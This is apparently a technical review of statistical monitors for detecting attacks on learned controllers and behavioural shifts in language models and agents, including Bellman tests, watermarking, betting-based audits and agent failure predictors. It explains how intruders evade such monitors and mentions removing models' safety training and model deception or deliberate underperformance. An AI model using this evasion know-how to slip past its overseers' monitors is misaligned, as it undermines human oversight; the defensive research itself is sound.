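The test is designed for the learning-based attack, in which the attacker has no model of the plant and learns about it from experience. The controller has no model either, because it learned its policy by trial and error. Detection therefore depends on whether the attacker or the controller has learned about the plant more accurately.

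### Q-functions and the Bellman equation

Many agents trained this way learn a *Q-function*. Q(x, u) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action u in state x and acts as well as possible afterwards. The value of a state, V(x), is the highest Q(x, u) available there. The *Bellman equation* links the Q-function to what happens in a single step:

Q(x, u) = Σ p(x′ | x, u) · [r + γV(x′)]

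The sum covers every possible next state x′, r is the reward for moving there, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the warehouse robot sets off down an aisle. On 80 percent of trips it reaches the far end, which earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state with a value of 5. On the other 20 percent a pallet blocks it, which earns nothing and leads to a state with a value of 2. With γ = 0.4:

Q = 0.8 × (1 + 0.4 × 5) + 0.2 × (0 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.56

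The robot can learn the 2.56 directly by averaging over many trips, without learning the 80 and 20 percent figures. But that average depends on those percentages, so it can help reveal readings generated with different ones.

### The Bellman deviation test

After each step, the monitor computes the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the learned Q and what the step delivered:

d = Q(x, u) − r − γV(x′)

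When the robot reaches the end of the aisle, d is 2.56 − 3 = −0.44. When a pallet blocks it, d is 2.56 − 0.8 = 1.76. Over many trips the average is 0.8 × (−0.44) + 0.2 × 1.76 = 0.

Suppose an intruder has listened for a while and estimates that pallets block only 10 percent of trips. The false readings then average 0.9 × (−0.44) + 0.1 × 1.76 = −0.22. Only this average is wrong; each false reading looks normal by itself, because the robot often reaches the end and sometimes gets blocked.

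The test has three steps:

1. Keep a separate average of d for every combination of state and action.
2. Leave out the combinations that have occurred too rarely for their averages to settle.
3. Take the largest remaining average, ignoring its sign, and raise an alarm if it exceeds (1 + γ)ε.

Here ε is an upper limit on the error in the learned Q-function for any state and action. The threshold allows for this error. The learned Q(x, u) can be wrong by up to ε, and so can the learned value of the next state, which is multiplied by γ. When the readings are genuine, every average therefore settles within (1 + γ)ε of zero.

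False readings shift the average by an amount that Rani and Franceschetti call the *value drift*, although here its cause is tampering:

Φ(x, u) = Σ [p(x′ | x, u) − p̂(x′ | x, u)] · [r + γV(x′)]

The intruder's estimate of each probability is p̂. For the aisle, Φ = −0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.22, as before. Errors in the learned Q-function can cancel up to (1 + γ)ε of this shift, so the average settles at least |Φ| − (1 + γ)ε away from zero. That is certain to exceed the threshold if:

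|Φ| > 2(1 + γ)ε

With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.07 and the value drift must be above 0.14. The aisle, at 0.22, meets this condition.

If an intruder interferes only a fraction ν of the time, Rani and Franceschetti show that the average shifts by νΦ, where Φ is the value drift, so ν|Φ| must be above 0.14 to guarantee detection. For interference half the time, the value drift must be above 0.28, and the drift in the aisle is smaller than that. The alarm may still go off, because with an accurate Q-function the average would settle at 0.11, which is above the threshold. But an unlucky combination of learning errors could pull the average down to 0.04, which is too low to set off the alarm.

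The original version of the test was harder to use because its threshold depended on a lower bound on the error in the intruder's model, which operators would rarely know. The 2026 version needs only ε and γ.

### Who has learned for longer

Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on a simulated walk along 11 positions, numbered −5 to 5. The agent chooses to step left, stay or step right. It lands where it intended 60 percent of the time, one position off 30 percent, and two positions off 10 percent. The reward is 5 in the middle and falls to 0 at the ends, where the agent gets stuck. The discount factor is 0.4.

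In the first demonstration, the agent trained for five episodes of 1,000 steps and the intruder listened to one. The largest average stayed below the threshold when the readings were genuine and settled above it when they were false. Rani and Franceschetti then varied both learning times, with 1,000 trials for each combination. On a plot of one learning time against the other, a straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low rates. If the intruder listens for twice as long, the agent must train for about twice as long to keep the same chance of detection. The researchers counted only detections in these trials, so the plot does not show how often the test would raise false alarms.

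The straight line agrees with the theory. The intruder's error and the agent's error both shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the learning time, so their ratio stays the same if both times double. If the agent stops learning, an intruder that keeps learning becomes harder to detect. For example, if the intruder listening to the warehouse robot waits four times as long before attacking, the typical value drift halves from 0.22 to 0.11, which is below the 0.14 needed for guaranteed detection.

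The required training time also depends on the discount factor γ. In the theory, it is proportional to (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for the simulation's γ of 0.4, about 3,600 for 0.9 and nearly 4 million for 0.99, a common choice in practice. The formula shows how training time scales rather than the exact number of steps, but it suggests that the simulation was an easy case.

Rani and Franceschetti also state that no detection algorithm can do better than this linear relation. But their proof assumes that reliable detection requires |Φ| > 2(1 + γ)ε, a condition they derived for their own test, so it doesn't rule out a better result from a detector that works without the Q-function.

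### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem requires the *smallest* value drift, over all states and actions, to exceed 2(1 + γ)ε. But the alarm depends on the *largest* average, so one state-action combination with a large drift is enough to trigger it. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, although Rani and Franceschetti describe it as both. In their simulation, an agent at either end of the walk always stays there. An intruder who has seen this once after a given action knows the outcome exactly, which makes the smallest drift zero. The theorem then guarantees nothing, but the readings from other positions can still reveal the intruder. A condition based on the largest drift among frequently visited combinations would fit the algorithm better.

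The guarantee also holds only in the limit of infinite data. In the aisle example, d has a standard deviation of 0.88. After 100 normal trips, the average would exceed the threshold of 0.07 about 43 percent of the time, even with a perfect Q-function. Reducing this false-alarm rate to 1 percent takes about 1,050 trips for a single check of one combination. The published algorithm leaves out combinations with too few visits but does not specify how many are enough.

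A late attack takes longer to detect because the test averages over the whole history. If 10,000 normal trips come first, the intruder can falsify about 4,700 more before the average reaches 0.07. Rani and Franceschetti prove that a delayed start makes no difference in the long run, but the plant may be destroyed before the test detects the attack. A CUSUM of the same errors would avoid much of this delay by resetting to zero, but they do not analyse one.

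Marelli, Sui and colleagues point out a related problem with guarantees of this type in *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). If "detectable" means that an attack changes the long-run statistics, then any attack that eventually stops is undetectable. Their practical test therefore uses a sliding window, and they suggest running a long and a short window together, as Greenberg and Mannor did with rewards. Their test for linear systems does need a model of the plant.

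Operators must also know ε. Rani and Franceschetti suggest estimating an upper limit by bootstrap. If the estimate is too low, normal operation can cause false alarms, and if it is too high, the test misses attacks. The limit must hold for every combination of state and action. That is feasible for the 33 combinations in the simulation, but a robot with cameras may never see exactly the same state twice. It would need a neural network to estimate Q, and such networks rarely have a proven error limit. Rani and Franceschetti leave deep networks to future work.

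They also leave open whether the method can detect drift in the environment. A slippery floor changes the probabilities of the next state just as an intruder's poor estimate does, so it should shift the same averages.

Finally, the test can detect only changes that affect expected reward and value. In the simulated walk, positions 3 and −3 have the same reward and value. An intruder could report one in place of the other without shifting any average, even though the agent would seem to jump six positions in one step.

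### Checking whether each transition is familiar

A record of normal transitions would expose that jump immediately. In *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2024) treat each transition as one point consisting of the state, the action, the next state and the reward. They collected 25,000 attack-free transitions for each of four simulated tasks and grouped them into up to 1,024 clusters. Once deployed, the detector finds the cluster centre nearest to each new transition and raises an alarm if the distance is too large.

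In their example of a three-by-three maze, the agent moves up one square and the intruder reports that it has moved up two. The starting square and the reported square are both familiar, but no normal move covers two squares, so the transition is far from every cluster.

Majadas and colleagues tested several strategies for falsifying the agent's observations. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across strategies, with 1,024 clusters.

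| Task | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 100 squares | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Cart-pole | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Mountain car | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Acrobot | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The grid has so few possible transitions that each normal one can have its own cluster. The other tasks are continuous, so even normal transitions lie some distance from the cluster centres. Mountain car was the hardest because small changes in position or speed were enough to mislead the agent.

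These figures depend on a strict threshold, which Majadas and colleagues set for each cluster at the average distance of its members from the centre. If the distances are spread evenly around that average, about half of all normal transitions will trigger an alarm. An operator would need to raise the threshold, and the detector would then miss more attacks. The AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, was above 0.8 in the grid and cart-pole tasks but lower for some attacks in the other two.

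Some false alarms occurred because a successful attack can end while the agent is in an unfamiliar place. The agent's next readings are genuine but resemble nothing in the reference data. Majadas and colleagues count these alarms as errors, but an operator would probably want to know that the agent was somewhere it had never been.

Clustering can detect an impossible jump from a single transition, but it cannot detect an intruder who reports blocked aisles on 10 percent of trips rather than 20, because each reported trip resembles earlier ones. The Bellman test can detect the wrong percentage, but only after many trips.

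### Learning the rule behind the readings

If the plant follows a simple enough rule, the monitor can learn the rule from the readings. Suppose a sensor reports 8, 6, 2 and −1, and each reading is a fixed combination of the two before it. These readings give two equations, which show that each reading equals the previous one minus half the one before that. The next reading must be −1 − 0.5 × 2 = −2, so if the sensor reports −1.8, something has interfered.

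*Data-Driven Attack Detection for Linear Systems* (Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2020) generalises this to any number of sensors. The monitor arranges overlapping stretches of past readings as the columns of a matrix. It extracts the patterns that the columns share, fits a linear rule for how those patterns change from one step to the next, and compares its predictions with the new readings. Krishnan and Pasqualetti prove that, once the monitor has collected enough informative data, it misses exactly the same attacks as a monitor with a perfect model, namely those that have no effect on the readings.

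Learning the rule takes time. In a simulation with 50 state variables and 10 sensors, a monitor with the correct model was ready after 15 steps, while the data-driven monitor needed 164. In theory, 65 would have been enough if the engineers had known the best length for the stretches. Both monitors immediately detected a single false command at step 249. The data-driven monitor has no protection against attacks while it is learning, so that period must be free of attacks.

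The proof requires a linear system that does not change over time and readings that contain no noise. Any mismatch then counts as an attack, but ordinary sensor noise would make every reading slightly off. The proof also assumes that the system receives no input unless it is under attack, so a robot's normal commands would need separate treatment. Krishnan and Pasqualetti leave noise, nonlinear systems and systems that change over time to future work.

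### A forecasting model trained on other data

*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) avoids training a model on the plant's data by using TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google trained on billions of data points from many fields. TimesFM predicts each sensor's next reading from its recent ones. The detector measures how large and how correlated the forecast errors are during a clean period, then raises an alarm when the combined error is unusually large.

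The first test used a simulated weight on a spring with three sensors. The detector had 20 clean steps for calibration. The intruder recorded 21 steps, then replayed them in a loop. The table compares the detector's results over 20 trials with those of a conventional detector that had the correct equations.

| | False alarms before the attack | Alarms during the replay, which began at step 71 |
|---|---|---|
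| TimesFM | 0.5% | From step 91 onwards |
| Detector with the correct equations | 2.8% | Steps 91 to 93 only |

The replay was hard to detect because the spring completes a cycle about every 20.9 steps, so the 21-step recording nearly matched the readings an untampered sensor would have given. The alarms began around when the recording started to repeat.

The alarms' duration is weaker evidence than their start time. The detector adds a reading to its recent history only if there is no alarm. This keeps false data out of the forecasts, but after an alarm the forecasts may rely on old readings while the signal changes. A single alarm could then cause more, even if the attack has stopped.

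Anand and colleagues also used full knowledge of the equations to design attacks that would raise no more alarms than usual in the conventional detector. TimesFM detected these too, both on the spring and on a simulated power network with 34 sensors. But the intruder in these tests did not know about the second detector. When the researchers let an intruder query it and adjust the attack, the largest error the intruder could cause without detection fell from 0.637 to 0.007. This result is encouraging, but it comes from ten trials with one search method that ran for 20 rounds, and a more determined intruder might do better.

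On the power network, TimesFM raised somewhat too many false alarms. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the short calibration period, in which the detector had to estimate 595 variances and covariances from 200 clean steps.

Robots are also harder to monitor this way because TimesFM forecasts each sensor from its own history, without using the controller's commands. Neither test system received any commands. If a robot's controller orders a sharp turn, the genuine readings may look surprising, and false readings that show the robot continuing straight ahead may look normal.

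### Secret signals in the commands

A replay can also defeat the Bellman test. If the warehouse robot always takes the same action in the same situation, the replayed readings make it repeat its recorded actions. The recorded outcomes were real responses to those actions, so a long recording produces normal averages.

*Watermarking* breaks this match. The controller adds a small random amount to every command, keeps it secret, and checks whether the readings respond to it. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains the idea with a plant that has one reading, y, and one command, u:

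y[t+1] = a · y[t] + b · u[t] + noise

Let a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. If the reading is 10 and the command is 2, the next reading should be about 10. A watermark of +0.4 raises this to 10.2. Suppose the intruder's recording comes from a time when the watermark was −0.3, so the recorded next reading is about 9.85. Noise may hide this gap of 0.35 at a single step, but similar gaps occur at every step, and the monitor can combine the evidence from all of them.

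Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, derive the most powerful test for a single reading. If the reading is honest, it should differ from the watermark's expected effect, φ, only by ordinary variation, with variance W. If it is a replay, it has no relation to φ and a variance of W + U, where U is the variance that watermarks add to the readings. With one sensor, and y measured from its normal average, the test raises an alarm when this score is high:

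(y − φ)²/W − y²/(W + U)

During a replay, each reading adds an average of U/W − ½ ln(1 + U/W) nats of evidence. The last column shows roughly how many readings would make the data 100 times more probable under a replay than under honest sensing, if each reading provided independent evidence.

| Watermark variance compared with ordinary variance (U/W) | Evidence per reading, in nats | Readings needed |
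|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 916 |
| 10% | 0.052 | 88 |
| 100% | 0.65 | 7 |

*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) notes that a stronger watermark makes detection faster but control worse. For example, a robot whose wheels jerk at random delivers boxes less smoothly. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, the loss in control performance grows in proportion to the variance of the watermark. They look for the watermark that is easiest to detect for a given loss. Usually this watermark puts all the randomness into one fixed combination of commands, such as steering left and right while keeping the speed constant.

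### How much plant knowledge a watermark needs

To compute φ, the monitor needs figures for how strongly a random push affects later readings. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, a push of 0.4 raises the next three readings by 0.2, 0.18 and 0.162. If these figures are wrong, genuine readings will also seem to respond incorrectly. According to Liu and colleagues, most watermarking methods require precise knowledge of the plant.

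Their own method learns the plant's responses from records of past watermarks and readings. But the best watermark pushes the plant in only one direction, so it gives no information about how the plant responds in others. Their algorithm therefore approaches the best watermark gradually, slowly enough for the estimates to become accurate. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values, but only for stable linear systems. Presumably the readings must also be genuine while the algorithm learns.

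Watermarks are harder to design for nonlinear plants, as *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) points out, and harder still if the sensor is a camera. Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, replace the equations with a neural network. Their example is a robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm:

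1. An encoder reduces each camera image to a short list of numbers.
2. The network predicts how these numbers will change over the next few steps, given the watermarked commands.
3. The monitor subtracts the predictions from the encoded images and standardises the differences using normal records.
4. A version of CUSUM for lists of numbers adds up the differences and raises an alarm when the total is large enough.

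A second learned policy adjusts the watermark's strength according to the monitor's current confidence that there is an attack. This policy is penalised during training when the robot comes too close to the person. If evidence of an attack persists, a simpler controller brings the arm to a smooth stop without using the camera.

This design needs no equations for the images, but much like PEDM, it depends on a learned model of the plant, which must be accurate enough to show the watermark's small effect. According to Parameshwaran and colleagues, a replay leaves the average difference roughly unchanged and only increases the spread. CUSUM usually detects changes in the average, so here it must rely on larger random swings. The paper's separate confidence estimate compares how probable the data are with and without an attack, so it can use the wider spread directly.

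The method also assumes that the arm's own position and speed sensors are trustworthy and that the intruder cannot observe the watermark. Every scheme of this kind must keep its watermark secret. As Rani and Franceschetti note, an intruder who knew the plant perfectly and could see the commands would be undetectable, because the false readings would have the same distribution as genuine ones.

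## Can a test show that a language model or agent is behaving differently?

An engineer who monitors a plant has to work with whatever readings arrive. A language model is easier to test in one respect: the tester chooses the inputs, and can send the same prompt to an old version and a new one. Deciding what to compare is harder. Most models choose their words partly at random, so two answers to one prompt usually differ even if nothing has changed, and an update can reword every answer without making any of them worse. (Detecting any change at all in a hosted model is a separate problem with its own tests.)

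*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes *behavioural shift auditing*, which scores each of a model's answers for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and tests whether the distribution of scores has changed. A developer could use it to check whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) has had side effects elsewhere. A regulator with no access to the model's internals could use it to check that the model still behaves like the certified version.

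### Betting on a difference in scores

Suppose the warehouse company answers its customers with a language model, and the supplier has just updated it. The audit compares the earlier version, called the baseline, with the current one:

1. The auditor sends a new prompt to both versions.
2. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, here for rudeness. The baseline's score is b and the current version's is b′.
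3. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than one half. The *betting score* is S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
4. The wealth starts at 1 and follows the rule Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × Sₙ. The alarm comes when it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5 percent limit on false alarms.
5. The network trains on all the scores so far, to make the average logarithm of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) as large as possible. Then the next round begins.

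The table works through three rounds, first with no tolerance and then with ε = 0.05, which divides each round's factor by 1.051.

| Round | b | b′ | φ(b) | φ(b′) | Factor without tolerance | Wealth without tolerance | Wealth with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 0.94 |

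In round 1 the network has no data, so in this example it outputs zero and bets nothing. The current version's answer is ruder. The network then learns to give low scores a positive value and high scores a negative one, and the bet wins in round 2. In round 3 the baseline's answer happens to be ruder, and the bettor loses a quarter of the wealth.

If both versions have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, whatever the network has learned. Without tolerance, the expected factor is therefore 1, so the wealth is an e-process and the 5 percent limit holds for any number of prompts. The bound on q keeps every factor between 0 and 2, exclusive, so the alarm cannot go off before the fifth prompt.

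With a tolerance of ε, the null hypothesis is that the distance between the two versions is at most ε. This distance is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. Under the null hypothesis, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1.

The tolerance reduces the bettor's growth by ε nats per prompt, so the test can miss changes well above ε. Suppose every answer is either polite (0) or rude (1), the two versions' answers are independent, and rude answers rise from 10 to 20 percent. With q close to one half, the distance is about 0.1. Without a tolerance, the best possible bet gains about 0.020 nats per prompt, enough to reach 20 coins in roughly 150 prompts. With ε = 0.03, the bettor loses about 0.010 nats per prompt on average and will probably never reach 20 coins, although the distance is more than three times the tolerance.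 Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects every change beyond the tolerance, but only if the network finds bets that grow fast enough, and no such bets exist in this example.

### Models with their safety training removed

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three openly available models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on 50,000 harmful answers, which removed their safety training. They saved ten checkpoints of each model and compared every checkpoint with its original, using a commercial toxicity classifier as the scoring function.

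With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80 percent of the changes even for the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further from the original, often only a few hundred. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent over 4,000 prompts.

They also repeated an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every 25 prompts. It raised four false alarms in 72 runs, compared with one for the betting test. This difference is too small to conclude much from, and 160 uncorrected checks would normally cause many more than four false alarms. The ordinary test probably raised so few because the two sets of scores came from the same prompts, which makes them more alike than the test's formula assumes.

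The 5 percent limit on the chance of a false alarm applies to a single audit of any length, so repeated audits need a stricter threshold. With one audit a month, raising the threshold from 20 to 240 coins keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to at most 5 percent. In the example of rude answers, the higher threshold requires about 125 more prompts per audit.

### Choosing a tolerance

To set the tolerance, Richter and colleagues measured a difference they considered acceptable. For toxicity, they changed the settings that control how randomly Llama 3 chooses its words, which gave a distance of 0.0038. They then fine-tuned the model on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translation or describing computer code, and all five versions became more toxic. At low tolerances, the test detected all five in every run, but it detected each version less often as the tolerance approached that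 version's measured distance.

In two cases, a version supposedly within the tolerance set off the alarm in 3 of 24 runs. If the true alarm rate were 5 percent, three or more alarms in 24 runs would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. The measured distance may also have been too low, because the network used to measure it had limited training.

For translation, the researchers set the acceptable difference at 0.0072, the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. They compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translates much better, and the test detected the difference in nearly all 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

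For larger models, the same rule gave a higher tolerance, 0.0604, because worked examples helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 so much. With that tolerance, the test found no difference between Llama 3 and a larger Aya model in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was 0.123 and Llama 3's was 0.079. Operators therefore need to check what a tolerance allows in terms they care about, such as the number of bad translations.

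### Correcting an imperfect scorer

Random errors in the scores mainly slow the test down. When Richter and colleagues added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates. A scorer that rates every answer too harshly by the same amount also does little harm, because the error affects both versions. But if the scorer gives longer answers higher scores, for example, a change in length may be mistaken for a change in quality.

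Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use human labels to correct the scorer. Their method decides whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by less than a tolerance. Each prompt has an outcome Y, which is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. A language model acting as judge predicts the average outcome m for every prompt, and people label a few of them. Each label gives an estimate of the change in accuracy:

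Z = μ + (Y − m)/r

Here μ is the judge's average prediction over all prompts, and r is the probability of choosing this prompt relative to uniform selection. If every prompt has some chance of selection, the average of Z is the true change in accuracy, even if the judge is poor. The method bets on these estimates, so it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Using nearly all the labels where the judge is unsure can force the bettor to make much smaller bets. Suppose the judge assigns a 99 percent probability to only the new version answering a certain prompt correctly and 1 percent to only the old version doing so, so m = 0.98. If the method picks this prompt a tenth as often as uniform selection would, a label of −1 changes the estimate by −1.98/0.1 = −19.8. The bettor must not go broke if that label appears, so every bet has to be about a tenth as large as uniform selection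 would allow, even if the label never appears.

The three researchers therefore label each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. This method needed fewer labels than every alternative they tested, both in simulations and on two question-answering datasets. A standard rule based on the judge's uncertainty needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 percent.

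### When the scorer itself changes

The judge is often a commercial model that its supplier can update without notice. If it becomes stricter, an unchanged product appears to get worse. *Who Drifted* distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the product by using *anchors*, a fixed set of old answers that people have rated. The current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. Changes to the product cannot affect these old answers, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge.

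For a judge's score y and a human rating h, both between 0 and 1, the monitor rescales the gap to g = (y − h + 1)/2. It bets that the average of g has moved from θ, the average for the original judge. One bet gains if the judge becomes harsher, and another if it becomes more lenient. Five rating criteria make ten bets, so to limit false alarms to 10 percent, the monitor raises an alarm only when at least one bet reaches 100 coins.

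The paper tests this on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries. Each setting had 60 runs of 1,200 items. The judge changed at item 300, and every fifth item came with one of 200 anchors. In one setting, a newer, more lenient Gemini model replaced the original judge. In another, the original judge was told to score more strictly. The comparison includes a z-test on a rolling window, which the paper describes as standard industry practice, and Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM whose threshold came from 60 unchanged streams. Only alarms after the change count as detections.

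| | False alarms with no change | New judge detected | Stricter instructions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers: e-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Assistant answers: rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Assistant answers: Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| Summaries: e-process | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Summaries: rolling z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| Summaries: Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 100% |

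The uncorrected z-test raised an alarm in every run with a change of judge, but in 16 of 60 runs on assistant answers the alarm came before the change. The e-process was slower. For the new judge, its median delay was about 500 items, or 100 anchors.

A second monitor tracks the product's scores, and a rule combines the two alarms. The rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm. It attributes the change to the product if only the product alarm goes off.

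Attribution therefore depends on timing. Stricter instructions for the judge lower the product's scores too, so the product alarm may come too early for the anchors to correct it. On assistant answers, the rule wrongly blamed the product in 29 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 items, and in 10 of 120 with a waiting period of 300. It did much worse with only 50 anchors and one scored every 20 items, blaming the product in 48 of 60 runs after a large artificial change in the judge. The mathematical guarantee covers only the opposite mistake, blaming the judge when only the product changed.

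In half of those 120 runs, the product had also gotten worse. The paper still counts "judge" as the correct verdict in these runs because the product's scores are no longer reliable. Operators who receive that verdict still have to retest the product with a judge they trust.

The proof also treats θ as exact, which it is if an unchanged judge always gives the same anchor the same score. This held in the experiments because they used stored scores. A live judge whose scores vary from call to call would have to score each anchor many times at the start, because an error in θ would look like a small, permanent change.

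### Predicting whether one run will fail

*AgentAssay* (2026) compares versions of agents that carry out multi-step tasks by running them repeatedly, and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Stopping as soon as there was enough evidence reduced the number of trials by 78 percent. But comparing versions doesn't help an operator whose agent is going wrong in the middle of a task.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, address single runs. They start with a *verifier*, a model that scores each step, for instance with its estimate of the probability that the run will succeed. Low scores may be normal early in a hard task, so the researchers learn what sequences of scores look like in successful and failed runs. After step t, the evidence of failure is the ratio:

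Mₜ = p(scores so far | the run fails) / p(scores so far | the run succeeds)

Nobody knows these probabilities, so a simple classifier for each step estimates the run's chance of success, g, from the scores so far. If π is the share of all runs that succeed, Bayes' rule gives:

Mₜ = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

If 60 percent of runs succeed, and after three steps the classifier gives the current run a 30 percent chance of success, then M = (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 3.5. These scores are therefore 3.5 times as probable in a failing run as in a successful one.

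If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and setting the alarm to go off at 1/α would keep the chance of a false alarm at or below α. An estimated ratio doesn't guarantee this, so E-valuator sets its threshold from the highest M in each of a separate set of successful runs, much as FAIL-Detect does for robots. Given how Sadhuka and colleagues divide the error allowance, the alarm never goes off if this step has fewer than 49 successful runs for an overall limit of 10 percent, or fewer than 116 for a limit of 5 percent.

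E-valuator was tested with three agents on six datasets of math problems and factual questions. The table shows the results for HotpotQA, the dataset whose questions require facts from several documents, with a false-alarm limit of 40 percent.

| | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Same ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
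| Verifier's score, used directly | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

Most operators would not accept a false-alarm limit as loose as 40 percent. The last two methods also had very different false-alarm rates from E-valuator, so part of the gap in detection reflects how many of the allowed false alarms each method raised.

Stopping runs early when they are likely to fail can save money. On the MATH dataset, E-valuator kept 86 percent of the correct answers while using 84 percent of the original tokens (the units of text that a model generates). Skipping 16 percent of the questions at random would have kept about 84 percent of the correct answers, so the gain was tiny. The improvement was clearer on its best dataset, where it kept up to 90 percent of the accuracy with 80 percent of the tokens.

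### A simpler threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) asked in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* whether the ratio is necessary. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. One version sets the threshold by ranking safe calibration runs, as in the conformal methods for robots. If the false-alarm limit is 10 percent, at most nine of 99 calibration runs may trigger an alarm. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with high probability, as E-valuator does.

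On mathematical problems, the stricter version detected about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated form of E-valuator. The form that uses 1/α directly exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5 and 10 percent on one of the two models tested, which confirms that estimated ratios need calibration. These findings seem to conflict with the poor result for a calibrated threshold on HotpotQA, but the verifiers may explain the difference. On HotpotQA, a general-purpose language model wrote its probability as text, while Schirmer and colleagues used a model trained to check mathematical steps.

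The two papers' results on speed also conflict. In Sadhuka and colleagues' tests on MATH, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, and the alternatives took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found the fixed threshold faster on the same dataset, with alarms about halfway through a run. But they measured speed only on the failures that each method detected, so a method that also catches difficult failures late in the run looks slower, even if it is just as quick on the easy ones.

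The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors detected nearly all harmful answers in one dataset when they used a verifier trained to spot harmful text as a model writes it. They detected fewer than 80 percent when they used a general safety classifier on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Using the model's own confidence in its words instead of the mathematical verifier takes almost no computation, but it cut detection from above 90 percent to about 50 percent at a false-alarm limit of 30 percent. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that if successful and failed runs produce the same distribution of scores, no test on those scores can do better than guessing.

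When failures are dangerous, an operator may prefer to limit missed failures and accept however many false alarms result. The fixed threshold allows this. Schirmer and colleagues say E-valuator does not, but Sadhuka and colleagues note that it would if its two hypotheses were swapped. The swapped test would measure the evidence that a run is succeeding, and the operator would have to treat every run without enough of it as a failure.

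Both methods judge each run separately, so neither directly shows that an agent has changed. Operators could look for a change by counting alarms. If the monitor flags 80 percent of failed runs and 10 percent of successful ones, a doubling of the failure rate from 10 to 20 percent raises the share of flagged runs from 17 to 24 percent. Each run then provides about 0.016 nats of evidence that the rate has changed, compared with 0.044 if someone checked every outcome, so detection takes nearly three times as many runs. A change in the verifier or in the difficulty of the tasks could produce the same rise.

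### Behaviours nobody scores

A toxicity audit can't show that a model has started to invent facts. Richter and colleagues note that nobody can yet reliably score some of the most worrying behaviours, such as deception or deliberate underperformance, from prompts and answers alone. Coarse scores can also miss changes. *RADE* (2026) proposes tracking how often an update changes the type of outcome, for example from answering to declining, but acknowledges that this measure cannot detect a change in what an answer says. An agent can also start reaching the same result in a different way. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends monitoring an agent's written reasoning as well as its outputs, but treats written reasoning only as a proxy, since stable written reasoning does not prove that the hidden reasoning is unchanged.

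In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the monitor learn what to score. Before each new item arrives, the monitor uses past items to propose a function f that should be higher after a change. The return on the bet is f's value on the new item minus its average over a fixed set of normal items. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions as f. When the researchers raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience from 52 to 88 percent, this version soon found the right question and detected the change faster than the other practical methods. A fixed monitor built around the word "ambience" was slow because its numerical representation of the topic matched the actual reviews poorly.

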